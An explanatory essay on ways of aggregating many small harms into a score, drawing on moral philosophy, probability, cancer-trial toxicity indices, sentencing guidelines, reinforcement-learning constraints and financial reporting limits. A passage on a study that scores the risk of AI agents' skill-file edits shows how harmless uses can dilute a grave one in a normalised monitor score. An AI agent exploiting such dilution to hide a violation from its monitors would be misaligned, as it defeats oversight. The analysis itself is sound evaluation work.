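The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a counterexample in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand has been mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon holds that they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. The example works only if readers agree. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post from that year's tournament, Bertram (2006) doubted that most people would.

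Critics of adding up harms across people reject different steps. Henning separates those who deny that benefits to several people make up a greater overall good, such as John Taurek and Robert Nozick, from those who deny that one must always do the most good in that sense, such as Scanlon. Taurek's view is more radical. As Munoz (2022) describes that view in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, five people's headaches are no worse than a sixth person's headache. Someone who agrees with Taurek will reject a total across victims as a measure of harm. Scanlon's position allows the total as a measure, but not as the basis for deciding whom to help.

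Norcross (1997) gives the best-known defence of adding up harms in *Comparing Harms*. He argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one innocent person's death. Billions of mild headaches are surely worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The chain continues through increasingly severe injuries until some number of mutilations is worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive (whenever X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is worse than Z), then enough headaches are worse than a death.

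Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either deny a step in the chain or give up transitivity. The most natural step to deny is the one at death, but Norcross points out that this commits a person to the view that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

Larry Temkin preferred to question transitivity, using a version of the chain in which all the pain falls on one person. A very long life contains two years of torture. Another life of the same length has slightly milder pain for twice as long, and so on until the pain is only a hangnail that lasts for millions of years. Each life seems worse than the one before it, yet the hangnail life seems better than the torture life. Temkin offered a scoring model to explain this. Torture can score up to 10, with two years of it at 7, while a hangnail scores at most 1, however long it lasts. Norcross replied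 that the model contradicts the chain. If every life is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising from 7, so they can't end at 1 or below. This seems right, so a scorer who caps the total for trivial harms has to accept that, somewhere along the chain, making the harm slightly milder matters more than doubling how long it lasts.

Norcross also argues that people already trade lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and most people would lose only convenience. Yet few people think it is wrong not to impose one. Nobody can identify the victims of the higher limit, but Norcross doubts that this matters morally, since a governor who bombs a city is just as guilty even if nobody can tell which people the bomb killed.

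### Adding up only the relevant harms

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposes a compromise. He observes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden over saving one person's life, but would save that life over sparing any number of people a very minor harm. Under his principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", a person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. One then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum of the claims that count, weighted by strength.

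Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for which claims are strong enough to count against a graver one. It concerns a person who can use his own resources either to meet his own claim or to save a stranger's life. He may save himself from paraplegia but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so paraplegia is relevant to death and headaches are not, however many people have them. In a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% held that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% would put the life first in both cases, and only 4% accepted that enough of either could outweigh it. Voorhoeve warns that the sample was unrepresentative, probably even of philosophers.

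We can adapt his principle to acts by ignoring any act less than half as severe as the worst act in either sequence, then adding up the rest (the choice of half is arbitrary). Between A and B, A scores 90 and B's small discourtesies all drop out. Between A and C, C scores 600 and A scores 90. C is therefore the worst, followed by A and then B. Many people would find this order more sensible than the order by total.

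The price is that a sequence no longer has a score of its own. Against another record of small discourtesies, B would score 400 again. The comparisons can even go round in a circle:

- Three acts at 50 are worse than one at 90, because 50 is more than half of 90 and the sum is 150.
- Ten acts at 30 are worse than three at 50, because 30 is more than half of 50 and the sum is 300.
- One act at 90 is worse than ten at 30, because 30 is less than half of 90.

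Each comparison looks reasonable alone, but no sequence is the worst. The principle avoids the conclusion of Norcross's chain because it allows each link but does not allow the links to be joined. Critics object that the priority between two options should not depend on which other options are available, and a scorer who has to rank thousands of records would have good reason to agree.

All of this needs care when applied to acts. Scanlon and Voorhoeve appeal to the separateness of persons, the idea that each person has only one life to live and that a benefit to one doesn't make up for a loss to another. A driver's 200 discourtesies may fall on 200 strangers or on one colleague. If they all fall on the colleague, they build up in a single life, and this reason for not adding them no longer applies. A scorer therefore needs to know who suffered the trivial acts before deciding that they can't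 add up to something grave.

Voorhoeve also restricts his principle to cases where the outcomes are certain, whereas Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues from risk. He says it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one in a million risk of death. He says it is also better for those five million to face that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. By transitivity, one death is better than five million such headaches. Across the five million people, the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance of at least one is over 99% if the risks are independent, even though the risk may seem negligible to each person.

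### The chance of at least one grave event

Some harms are so serious that the main question is whether they will happen at all. If act $i$ has probability $p_i$ of causing a grave event, it has probability $1 - p_i$ of not causing one. For independent acts, multiplying these gives the chance of getting through the whole sequence safely. The chance of at least one grave event is what remains:

$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

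With 1,000 acts at a risk of 0.001 each, $R = 1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A strict limit on each act can therefore permit a very dangerous sequence. The expected number of grave events is exactly one, even though there is about a 37% chance of none, because there is also about a 26% chance of two or more.

When the risks are few and small, $R$ is almost the same as their sum. For ten acts that each carry a risk of 0.001, $R$ is 0.00996 and the sum is 0.01. The gap grows as sequences get longer, because the sum can keep rising but $R$ can't go above 1. Adding harmless acts doesn't lower $R$ or the total. But $R$ doesn't reflect how many grave events happen, so a future with ten collisions counts the same as a future with one.

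### When the acts are not independent

Dependence between the acts can change the 63% to almost any other probability. Suppose a program handles 1,000 payments, each with a 0.001 chance of going to the wrong account. All four cases below fit that description.

| How the errors arise | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment goes wrong independently | 63% | 1 |
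| One copy of the program in ten has a bug that misdirects each payment with probability 0.01 | 10% | 1 |
| One copy in 1,000 has a bug that misdirects every payment | 0.1% | 1 |
| Exactly one of the 1,000 payments has a wrong account number, and nobody knows which | 100% | 1 |

When the acts share a cause of failure, errors tend to occur together, so the formula that assumes independence overstates the chance of at least one error. The bug that misdirects every payment is still serious, because although it is rare, it causes 1,000 errors when it occurs. When one failure makes others less likely, as with the single wrong account number, the formula understates the chance of at least one error.

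A scorer who doesn't know the dependence can say only that $R$ lies between the largest $p_i$ and the sum of all the $p_i$. For the 1,000 payments, these bounds are 0.1% and 100%. The expected number of errors is one whatever the dependence, which is a good reason to report it alongside $R$.

### How normalising brings dilution back

Even when the acts are independent, $R$ stops being useful for comparing very long sequences, because most of them end up with nearly the same score. At a risk of 0.001 per act, $R$ is 99.3% after 5,000 acts and 99.995% after 10,000.

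Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, ran into this problem with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Text files known as skill files tell an agent how to do particular jobs, and the researchers wanted to track whether edits to these files made it more likely to seek out sensitive data. For each skill, they add up the changes over time and convert the sum into a probability $p_i$ of a violation. They then combine the skills with the at-least-one formula, treating them as independent. Because the result can drift towards 1 as an agent gains skills, even when each risk is low, they replace it with

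$$R_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \left(\prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i}\right)^{1/N}, \qquad N = \sum_i n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the agent used skill $i$ in some period. The part after the minus sign is a geometric mean, the $N$th root of a product of $N$ numbers. Here the numbers are the chances that each use is safe.

The root stops the drift, but the score is still a mean, so many harmless acts can mask a grave one. Suppose an agent uses its skills 1,000 times, once at a risk of 0.5 and 999 times at zero risk. If each $p_i$ is the risk of a single use, the chance of a violation is 50%, but the normalised score is $1 - 0.5^{1/1000}$, or about 0.0007. Another 9,000 zero-risk uses lower the score to about 0.00007, although the chance of a violation is still 50%.

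The formula also behaves oddly near certainty. Raising the probability for the risky use from 0.5 to 0.999999 brings the score to only about 0.014. If the probability is exactly 1, the product is zero and the score jumps to 1, however many safe uses the sequence contains.

Leshin and colleagues tested how well they could score single edits, but they offer these formulas only as initial heuristics. The normalised version is a reasonable measure of the risk of a typical use, so it can be used to compare a busy agent with an idle one. It doesn't measure how likely an agent is to have committed a violation.

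A scorer who wants to compare long sequences without bringing dilution back can take the logarithm of the product and leave out the root:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(1 - p_i)$$

This score is also a total, so harmless acts add nothing to it and it has no upper limit. At a risk of 0.001 per act, $H$ is about 5 after 5,000 acts and about 10 after 10,000. The single use at a risk of 0.5 scores 0.69, whether there are 999 harmless uses around it or a million. If the acts are independent, the chance of at least one grave event is $1 - e^{-H}$.

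## Scoring a sequence by its worst act

Under a total score, enough discourtesies outweigh a collision. Someone who rejects that result can score each sequence by its worst act instead, which gives 90 for A, 60 for C and 2 for B. Adding harmless acts or more discourtesies doesn't change those scores.

However, the peak does not reflect repetition. If a severity of 60 means a broken arm, C contains ten broken arms, but its score would be the same with one. The peak therefore ranks A as worse than C, which many people would dispute. A penalty based on the peak alone would also give a driver who has already broken one arm no reason to avoid breaking nine more, since the score would stay the same.

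The peak works best when a single act can settle the question, such as whether a driver has ever done something serious enough to lose a licence. It is a poor guide to harm that builds up over many acts. Investors measure losses of that kind with the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a high point to a later low.

### The expected peak

Suppose a driver plans ten deliveries, each with a 10% chance of a collision of severity 90 and otherwise no harm. The expected severity of each delivery is 0.1 × 90 = 9, so the highest expected severity is also 9. But a scorer could instead find the peak in each possible future and then average those peaks. If the deliveries are independent, the chance of no collision is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and

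$$E[\max_i X_i] = 90 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 58.6$$

The expected peak is at least as high as the highest expected severity of any single delivery. In every possible future, the peak is at least as high as the severity of any given delivery, so its average across futures must be at least as high as that delivery's average.

Changing the order of the two steps can reverse a ranking. A single delivery that is certain to do harm of severity 20 scores worse than the ten deliveries by highest expected severity (20 against 9), but much better by expected peak (20 against 58.6). Only the expected peak measures how bad the worst act is likely to be.

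The expected peak is also harder to calculate, because it depends on how the risks are connected. It is 9 if ice on a shared road means that either all ten deliveries end in a collision or none does, but 90 if exactly one of the ten is certain to end in a collision.

### Why longer records have higher peaks

Severity scores contain errors, and the highest score in a record is likely to have a large upward error. That error tends to grow with the number of acts. Suppose every act in a record really has severity 20, and a reviewer's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The second column below gives the expected peak. The third column is for a reviewer who only decides whether each act is grave, and who wrongly flags 1% of harmless acts.

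| Acts in the record | Expected peak (true severity 20) | Harmless records with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.7 | 10% |
| 100 | 32.5 | 63% |
| 200 | 33.7 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 36.2 | more than 99.99% |

The record of 1,000 acts looks about 30% worse than the record of ten when each is scored by its peak, even though all the acts in both are equally bad. The gap is wider if extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Peaks therefore can't be compared between records of very different length.

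The effect would remain even if every score were perfectly accurate, because someone who makes ten times as many deliveries has ten times as many chances of a bad one. That part of the growth is real if the score is meant to record the harm done, but misleading if it is meant to show how carefully someone drives.

One remedy is to compare equal numbers of acts. A reviewer could draw 50 acts at random from each record, but a sample of that size would miss the collision in A three times out of four. The reviewer could instead split the longer record into blocks as long as the shorter one and average the peaks of the blocks. This uses every act but brings back some dilution. If a record has five blocks of 200 acts, and one block contains a collision of severity 90 while the other four peak at severity 1, its average peak is 18.8.

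Another remedy is to have a second reviewer examine whatever the first one flags. If the second reviewer also wrongly flags 1% of harmless acts, and the two make their mistakes independently, both will flag a given harmless act once in 10,000 times. The share of harmless 200-act records that raise an alarm then drops from 87% to 2%. This adds little work, because the first reviewer flags only about two acts in each harmless record. But two reviewers with the same training may make the same mistakes, and the second can't catch a grave act that the first missed.

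A scorer can also average the few highest scores. With the five highest, A scores (90 + 4 × 1)/5 = 18.8, B scores 2 and C scores 60, so C becomes the worst of the three. One false alarm now raises the score about a fifth as much, and the five highest scores are all false alarms in only about 5% of harmless 200-act records. But a real collision also counts only a fifth as much, and the score still tends to rise with the length of the record.

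The number of acts in this average has to be fixed. If the scorer averages the worst 5% of acts instead, adding harmless acts lowers the score again. The worst 5% of A is ten acts with an average of 9.9, but after the driver adds 800 harmless acts, it is fifty acts with an average of 2.78.

### The worst side effect in a cancer trial

Doctors in cancer trials grade each side effect from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), with 3 for severe effects and 4 for life-threatening ones. According to *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*, the American and European drug regulators both rely on this scale. One patient may receive many grades over several cycles of treatment, so researchers need to summarise them. Razaee, Amini and colleagues (2020) report in *On the properties of the toxicity index and its statistical efficiency* that the most common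 summary in phase III trials, the large trials that compare treatments, is the patient's highest grade.

The grades are ordinal, which is a good reason to use the peak, because it depends only on their order. But the peak discards a lot of information. *A candidate gene study of capecitabine-related toxicity in colorectal cancer* took each patient's highest grade for each type of side effect across all treatment cycles, then used the highest of those as an overall score. A patient with severe diarrhoea in one cycle gets the same overall score as a patient with severe diarrhoea in every cycle and severe vomiting as well.

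*Challenges and Innovations in Phase I Dose-Finding Designs for Molecularly Targeted Agents* points out that several lower-grade side effects together may lead patients to drop out of a trial. The length problem also applies here. Patients who stay on a drug longer have more cycles in which something severe can happen, so a drug may look worse by highest grade partly because patients can bear it for longer.

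Readers of a published trial often can't check whether another scoring rule would change the result. *Use and misuse of common terminology criteria for adverse events* found that many reports gave only pooled, selected or worst side effects, which prevents a more detailed analysis.

### Putting a number on the second worst

Leximin compares the worst acts first, then, if those tie, the next worst, and so on. It would separate many patients who share a highest grade. Its drawback is that it gives an order without scores, but there is a way to attach scores to that order when the scale has only a few whole-number grades.

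Rogatko and colleagues proposed it in 2004 as the "toxicity index". List a patient's grades from highest to lowest, $x_{(1)} \ge x_{(2)} \ge x_{(3)}$ and so on. The index is

$$TI = x_{(1)} + \frac{x_{(2)}}{1 + x_{(1)}} + \frac{x_{(3)}}{(1 + x_{(1)})(1 + x_{(2)})} + \dots$$

For grades 3, 2 and 1, this gives 3 + 2/4 + 1/12, or about 3.58.

The whole-number part of the score is always the highest grade, because the later terms always add up to less than 1. Two effects at grade 3 score 3.75 and three score 3.94, but no number of them can reach 4, the score for a single life-threatening effect. A patient with one effect at grade 3 and any number at grade 2 scores below 3.75, so a second effect at grade 3 always raises the score more than any number of effects at grade 2.

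Razaee and colleagues proved that the index always puts patients in the leximin order, and that two patients get the same score only if they have the same number of effects at every grade. The mean has neither property. In one of their examples, a patient with six effects at grade 1 and two at grade 2 has a mean of 1.25, while a patient with two at grade 1 and one at grade 2 has a mean of 1.33. The first patient has more effects at both grades but a lower mean.

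The index requires whole-number grades. If doctors could give a grade of 3.5, one such effect would score 3.5 and two effects at grade 3 would score 3.75, which breaks the leximin order. On a long scale, the index also barely differs from the plain peak. With severities from 0 to 100, A scores 90.02 and C scores just under 61, so C's ten broken arms still score lower than a single act at 61.

Razaee and colleagues also compared how well different summaries detect a difference between two treatments. Under their statistical model, the index usually did better than the highest grade and much better than the mean. This result calls for some caution because Rogatko is one of the paper's authors and the model assumes that side effects occur independently, which is unlikely for pairs such as nausea and vomiting. The comparison also averages the index over all the patients on each treatment. Ranking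 two patients requires only the order of the grades, but an average score also depends on how far apart the grades are.

A doctor who thinks that ten moderate side effects are worse than one severe one will disagree with how a leximin index ranks patients, even if the index is very good at telling two drugs apart. The same doctor would object to the "equivalent toxicity score", which *Challenges and Innovations* also describes. This score starts from the highest grade minus one and adds a fraction between 0 and 1 for the other effects so, as with leximin, they can't lift a patient above someone whose worst effect is a grade higher.

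### The highest offence level plus an increment

American federal sentencing has a more generous rule for the remaining acts. The guidelines give each offence a level, up to 43, and a table turns the level and the defendant's criminal history into a recommended range of months in prison. When a defendant is convicted of several offences, or "counts", the court must combine their levels into one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) sets out a new rule for this, which takes effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervenes.

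Under the new rule, the court adds up the money or drugs involved in offences such as fraud, tax evasion and drug trafficking, so three sales of 10, 15 and 20 grams of cocaine count as 45 grams. For offences such as robbery, assault and murder, the court takes the highest offence level among the counts and raises it by up to five levels, depending on the number of counts. The table shows the results when every count is a robbery at level 22 and the defendant has little or no criminal history.

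| Robberies | Levels added | Combined level | Recommended months in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22 | 41–51 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 51–63 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 57–71 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 | 26 | 63–78 |
| 6 or more | 5 | 27 | 70–87 |

Six robberies lead to about 1.7 times the sentence for one, and a seventh adds nothing. Because repeated offences can add several levels, they can outweigh a single offence that is somewhat more serious, which never happens under the toxicity index. Six robberies at level 22 rank above one at level 26 but below one at level 28.

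Money and drugs are added up partly because counts are an unreliable unit. The Commission notes that each mailing in a mail fraud case may be a separate count, and that a pattern of embezzlement may consist of thefts that nobody can identify one by one. The total loss is the same however prosecutors divide it into counts. The number of counts does matter for violent offences, but the rule requires different victims or separate occasions, so a robbery and the conspiracy to commit it don't count as two. A scorer who worries about a clerk splitting one grave act into three milder ones could adopt a similar condition.

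The outgoing rule also starts from the highest level, but it takes the severity of the other offences into account. It first groups closely related counts. A group within four levels of the most serious one counts as a full unit, a group five to eight levels below counts as half, and lower groups don't count. The number of units determines how many levels are added. In one of the Commission's examples, a defendant committed three bank robberies at level 22 and one at level 28. That makes two and a half units, which adds three levels, for a combined level of 31. Under the new rule, four counts add four levels, for a combined level of 32.

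According to the Commission's earlier commentary, the old discounts kept minor offences from adding more punishment than they would carry if prosecuted separately. The new rule gives up that protection. A robbery at level 20 adds nothing to one at level 30 under the outgoing rule, but two levels under the new one. In other cases the new rule is more lenient, because it adds levels only for counts under the same guideline. A second robbery at the same level as the first adds two levels, while an unrelated burglary at that level adds nothing. It is hard to find a difference in harm that would justify treating the two offences differently.

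The U.S. Sentencing Commission's main argument for the change is that courts found the old rules confusing and sometimes misapplied them. It also expects the change to make little difference to sentences. Its *Multiple Counts* (2026) estimates that 93% of the 10,807 cases with multiple counts in fiscal year 2024 would have had the same sentence, and the average sentence would have fallen only from 99.5 months to 98.9.

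### The worst and last moments of remembered pain

People also give a lot of weight to the worst moment of an unpleasant experience when they have no rule to follow, but they combine it with the last moment. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while it slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which was still painful but less so. The researchers varied which trial came first.

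The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one. They had reported their discomfort throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it was about 8.4 in both, and over the extra 30 seconds of the longer trial it fell by 2.65 on average. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous reports, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

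The choice alone doesn't show that people rely on the worst and last moments, because adding milder pain lowers a plain average too. An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, which the 1993 paper summarises, is more informative. People read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes, and judged each episode as a whole. An equally weighted combination of the highest and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in their judgments, and adding the duration explained only another 3%. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The extra rating lowers the mean only from 5 to 4.75, but it lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6.

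In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern among patients having a colonoscopy. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds, then judged the whole procedure right afterwards and again a month later. The worst and final moments predicted those judgments well, but duration had no significant effect, even though the procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The doctors and nurses judged each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's reports, and their judgments also followed the worst and final moments. This result is the closest of these to the situation of a reviewer with a harm record, because the staff were judging harm to someone else, though none of the studies involved records of wrongdoing.

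These findings describe how people judge, but they don't make the peak and the end a good basis for a harm score. Kahneman and colleagues called the students' choice a mistake. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, and they didn't believe that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water.

A score that averages the peak and the end would also be easy to exploit. If the collision in A is the last act of the shift, the score is 90. If the driver then commits one more discourtesy, of severity 1, the score falls to 45.5.

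## Thresholds, counts and point systems

The peak measures how bad the worst act was, but a depot manager often needs only a decision, such as whether to suspend a driver. A *threshold rule* gives one by comparing something in the record with a fixed limit. Three kinds are common:

- Under an *any-act rule*, a single act at or above the limit condemns the whole sequence.
- Under a *count rule*, the scorer counts the acts at or above the limit and condemns the sequence if there are too many.
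- Under a *points rule*, each act adds points to a running total, and the response comes when the total reaches the limit.

Here are the results for the three example sequences with a limit of 50, using each act's severity as its points:

| Sequence | Any act at 50 or above? | Acts at 50 or above | When the running total reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | At the collision or the 50th act, whichever comes first |
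| B | No | 0 | At the 25th act |
| C | Yes | 10 | At the first act of severity 60 or the 50th act, whichever comes first |

All three sequences fail the points rule, including B, which contains nothing worse than a discourtesy. A higher limit would not fix this, because B's total is 400 and A's is 289, so B reaches any limit that A reaches. Point systems in actual use usually avoid the problem by giving no points for trivial acts.

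The any-act and count rules need only an ordinal scale, because the scorer only has to decide which acts are at least as bad as the limit. But they ignore all other differences in severity, so an act at 51 counts the same as one at 100. A hundred acts at 49 pass, with a total of 4,900, while a single act at 51 fails.

Errors in scoring make the jump at the limit worse. If a reviewer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, an act whose true severity is 49 has a 42% chance of scoring 50 or more, and an act at 51 has the same chance of scoring below 50. The jump is easier to defend when the response is also all or nothing, such as revoking a licence.

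### Three kinds of limit on a plan

If the sequence hasn't happened yet, its total harm $T$ is uncertain, and the planner has to decide what it means for $T$ to stay within a limit. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, described in Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). In this framework, the planner acts step by step, and each act affects the chances of what comes next. The planner minimises one quantity, such as delay, while keeping others within limits.

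For a budget $d$ and a small probability $\varepsilon$, the limit can take three forms:

$$E[T] \le d \qquad\qquad P(T > d) \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad P(T \le d) = 1$$

An *average limit*, the main case in Altman's book, keeps the expected total within the budget. A *chance limit*, described in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps the probability of going over budget below a stated level. An *absolute limit* requires the total to stay within the budget with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers seven forms of constraint, including average and absolute limits, that researchers use when training programs by trial and error.

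Each of the three limits can lead to a different choice. Suppose a depot wants to make as many deliveries as possible with a harm budget of 10, and the chance limit allows a 5% probability of exceeding that budget.

| Route | Deliveries | Possible total harm | Expected total | Chance of exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets | 100 | Always 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Country road | 140 | 90 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 9 | 10% |
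| Motorway | 120 | 600 with probability 0.02, otherwise 0 | 12 | 2% |

Under the average limit, the depot may use the town streets or the country road, so it picks the country road. Under the chance limit, it may use the town streets or the motorway, and it picks the motorway. Under the absolute limit, it may use only the town streets.

The motorway has the highest expected harm and the worst possible outcome. It still passes the chance limit because that limit doesn't account for how far over budget a bad outcome goes. Value at risk, a common measure of financial risk, has the same weakness.

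A limit on average damage doesn't guarantee that every run stays within budget, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a program that can either stop or repeat an act that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time. Under an absolute limit of 5, the best plan is to repeat the act five times and then stop. Under an average limit of 5, the paper's formula gives a plan that repeats the act with probability 5/6 at each step. This plan also does five units of damage on average, but about a third of runs do more than five, and about one in 38 does at least 20. Both plans earn the same average reward, so the average limit gives no reason to prefer the steadier one.

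An absolute limit prevents this, but Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits usually reduce performance. Strict limits can also rule out every useful plan. If any delivery could end in a serious collision, a driver can be certain of keeping within a budget of 10 only by staying in the depot.

Chance limits are hard to work with directly, so researchers often replace them with a limit on an average. For example, keeping the expected number of grave acts at or below 0.05 keeps the chance of at least one at or below 5%. The average limit can be much too strict when errors occur together, as with the rare bug that misdirects every payment. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable average limit implies a chance limit but is not equivalent to it.

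Average limits can also make a plan look unacceptable halfway through. Suppose the roads are icy on half of all days, and a plan does 20 points of harm on icy days and none on the others. Its expected harm is 10, which is within budget. Once the driver sees ice, the expected harm is 20, and a manager applying the same budget would reject the plan. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) found a related problem with limits on expected frequencies. The only optimal plan may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from every point it reaches. Limits on each actual run don't have this problem.

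An absolute limit is also easy to apply one act at a time. If a driver has a budget of 50 and has used 30, the next act can have a severity of at most 20. Wachi and colleagues prove that keeping every act within the remaining budget is equivalent to keeping the total within the original budget.

### Where to put the limit

A limit that is too low produces false alarms, and one that is too high misses grave acts. The best position depends on what each mistake costs. Let $F$ be the cost of investigating a harmless act and $M$ the cost of missing a grave one. If an act has probability $p$ of being grave, investigating it is worthwhile when

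$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a false alarm costs £100 and a miss costs £1,900. The depot should then investigate any act with more than a 5% chance of being grave. To turn this into a limit on the score, it needs to know how often acts with each score have turned out to be grave. Suppose a thorough check of 1,000 past acts gives these results:

| Score | Acts | Really grave | Share |
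|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 830 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 40–49 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 50–59 | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| 60 or above | 20 | 13 | 65% |

The share passes 5% in the 50–59 band, so the limit should be 50. The 53 false alarms and three misses at that limit cost £11,000 in total. A limit of 40 would cost £17,000, mostly in false alarms, and a limit of 60 would cost £14,000, mostly in misses. If a miss cost £9,900, any chance above 1% would justify an investigation, and the best of the three limits would be 40.

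American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, to help investigators find money laundering and other crimes. The Treasury set this limit in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An adjusted limit would have reached about $72,880 by 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Banks and other businesses filed roughly 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014–2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the government's search portal.

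Whether a report was opened doesn't establish whether it was useful or a false alarm. The IRS's criminal investigators defend the current limit. The agency reports a 98% conviction rate and more than $450 million in forfeited assets from its cases in fiscal years 2023–2025 that used bank filings. But those filings include other kinds of report, and the figures don't show how many cases needed a report of a sum between $10,000 and $72,880, which anyone judging a higher limit would need to know.

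The formula also suggests setting the limit lower where a given sum is more likely to come from crime, and higher where it is less likely. American policy is moving in both directions. In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Treasury was considering higher limits that would reflect how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That month the Treasury also renewed an order lowering the limit to $1,000 for businesses such as cheque cashers and money transmitters in parts of Texas and New Mexico. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* explains that the order targets money from Mexican drug cartels and runs until March 2027.

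### Splitting a deposit to stay below the limit

A depositor with $27,000 in cash might try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000. The clerk who logs one serious act as three milder ones uses the same trick. American law addresses split deposits in two ways.

One approach is to add up the parts before applying the limit, which the Treasury has required since 1987. eCFR's *Aggregation*, the current text of the regulation, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, comes to more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must include transactions at all its domestic branches. Deposits made over a weekend count towards the next business day, so a depositor can't gain extra days by spreading them over the weekend.

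But the depositor can still use three banks, or the same bank on three different days. A longer period would catch more splitting, but also more ordinary business. A shop that deposits $2,500 a day would pass $10,000 in every five-day week. Adding up transactions also causes problems. GAO found that some banks were unsure how to apply the requirement, and some police agencies said that large reports combining unrelated people were of no use to them.

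The other answer is to make the splitting itself a crime, called *structuring*, as Congress did in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. Splitting is a crime regardless of the amounts, the number of banks or the number of days, but only if the person did it to evade the report.

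That condition protects the shopkeeper, but it requires evidence of motive, which the amounts alone can't provide. *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for federal bank examiners describes a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. The bank should not assume that this is structuring, but it should review the customer's history and check for anything suspicious. Banks must file a separate report on transactions that look like deliberate splitting. According to testimony from the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of these reporting laws, a transaction below the $10,000 limit is one of the two most common reasons for reporting a customer as suspicious. The second system therefore also produces false alarms.

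### Penalty points on a driving licence

Driving licences in Great Britain combine a points rule with an any-act rule. Each offence that goes on the licence carries 1 to 11 points, according to the government's guide to *Penalty points (endorsements)*. A driver who collects 12 or more points within three years faces a six-month ban. The ban rises to 12 months for a second disqualification within three years and two years for a third, according to the guide to *Driving disqualifications*.

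No single offence carries 12 points, so a driver with a clean record could commit a very serious one without reaching the limit. A separate rule requires courts to ban drivers for at least 12 months for serious offences such as dangerous driving and drink-driving, however few points are already on the licence. Highway Code UK's *Annex 5*, an unofficial copy of the official guidance, adds that courts may ban a driver for any other offence that carries points, usually for between a week and a few months. This lets a court respond to an offence that falls just short of the compulsory rules.

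The spacing of offences matters because only points from the last three years count towards the ban. A driver who commits a 3-point offence every 11 months reaches 12 points on the fourth offence. One who does so every 13 months never has more than 9 points in any three-year period, so is never automatically banned. The limit is lower for new drivers, who lose their licence if they reach 6 points within two years of passing the test. The cost formula could justify this if an offence by a new driver is stronger evidence of danger.

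A running total also gives some warning, which an any-act rule does not. The Northern Ireland government's website, nidirect, describes penalty points as a warning to drivers that further offences could lead to disqualification.

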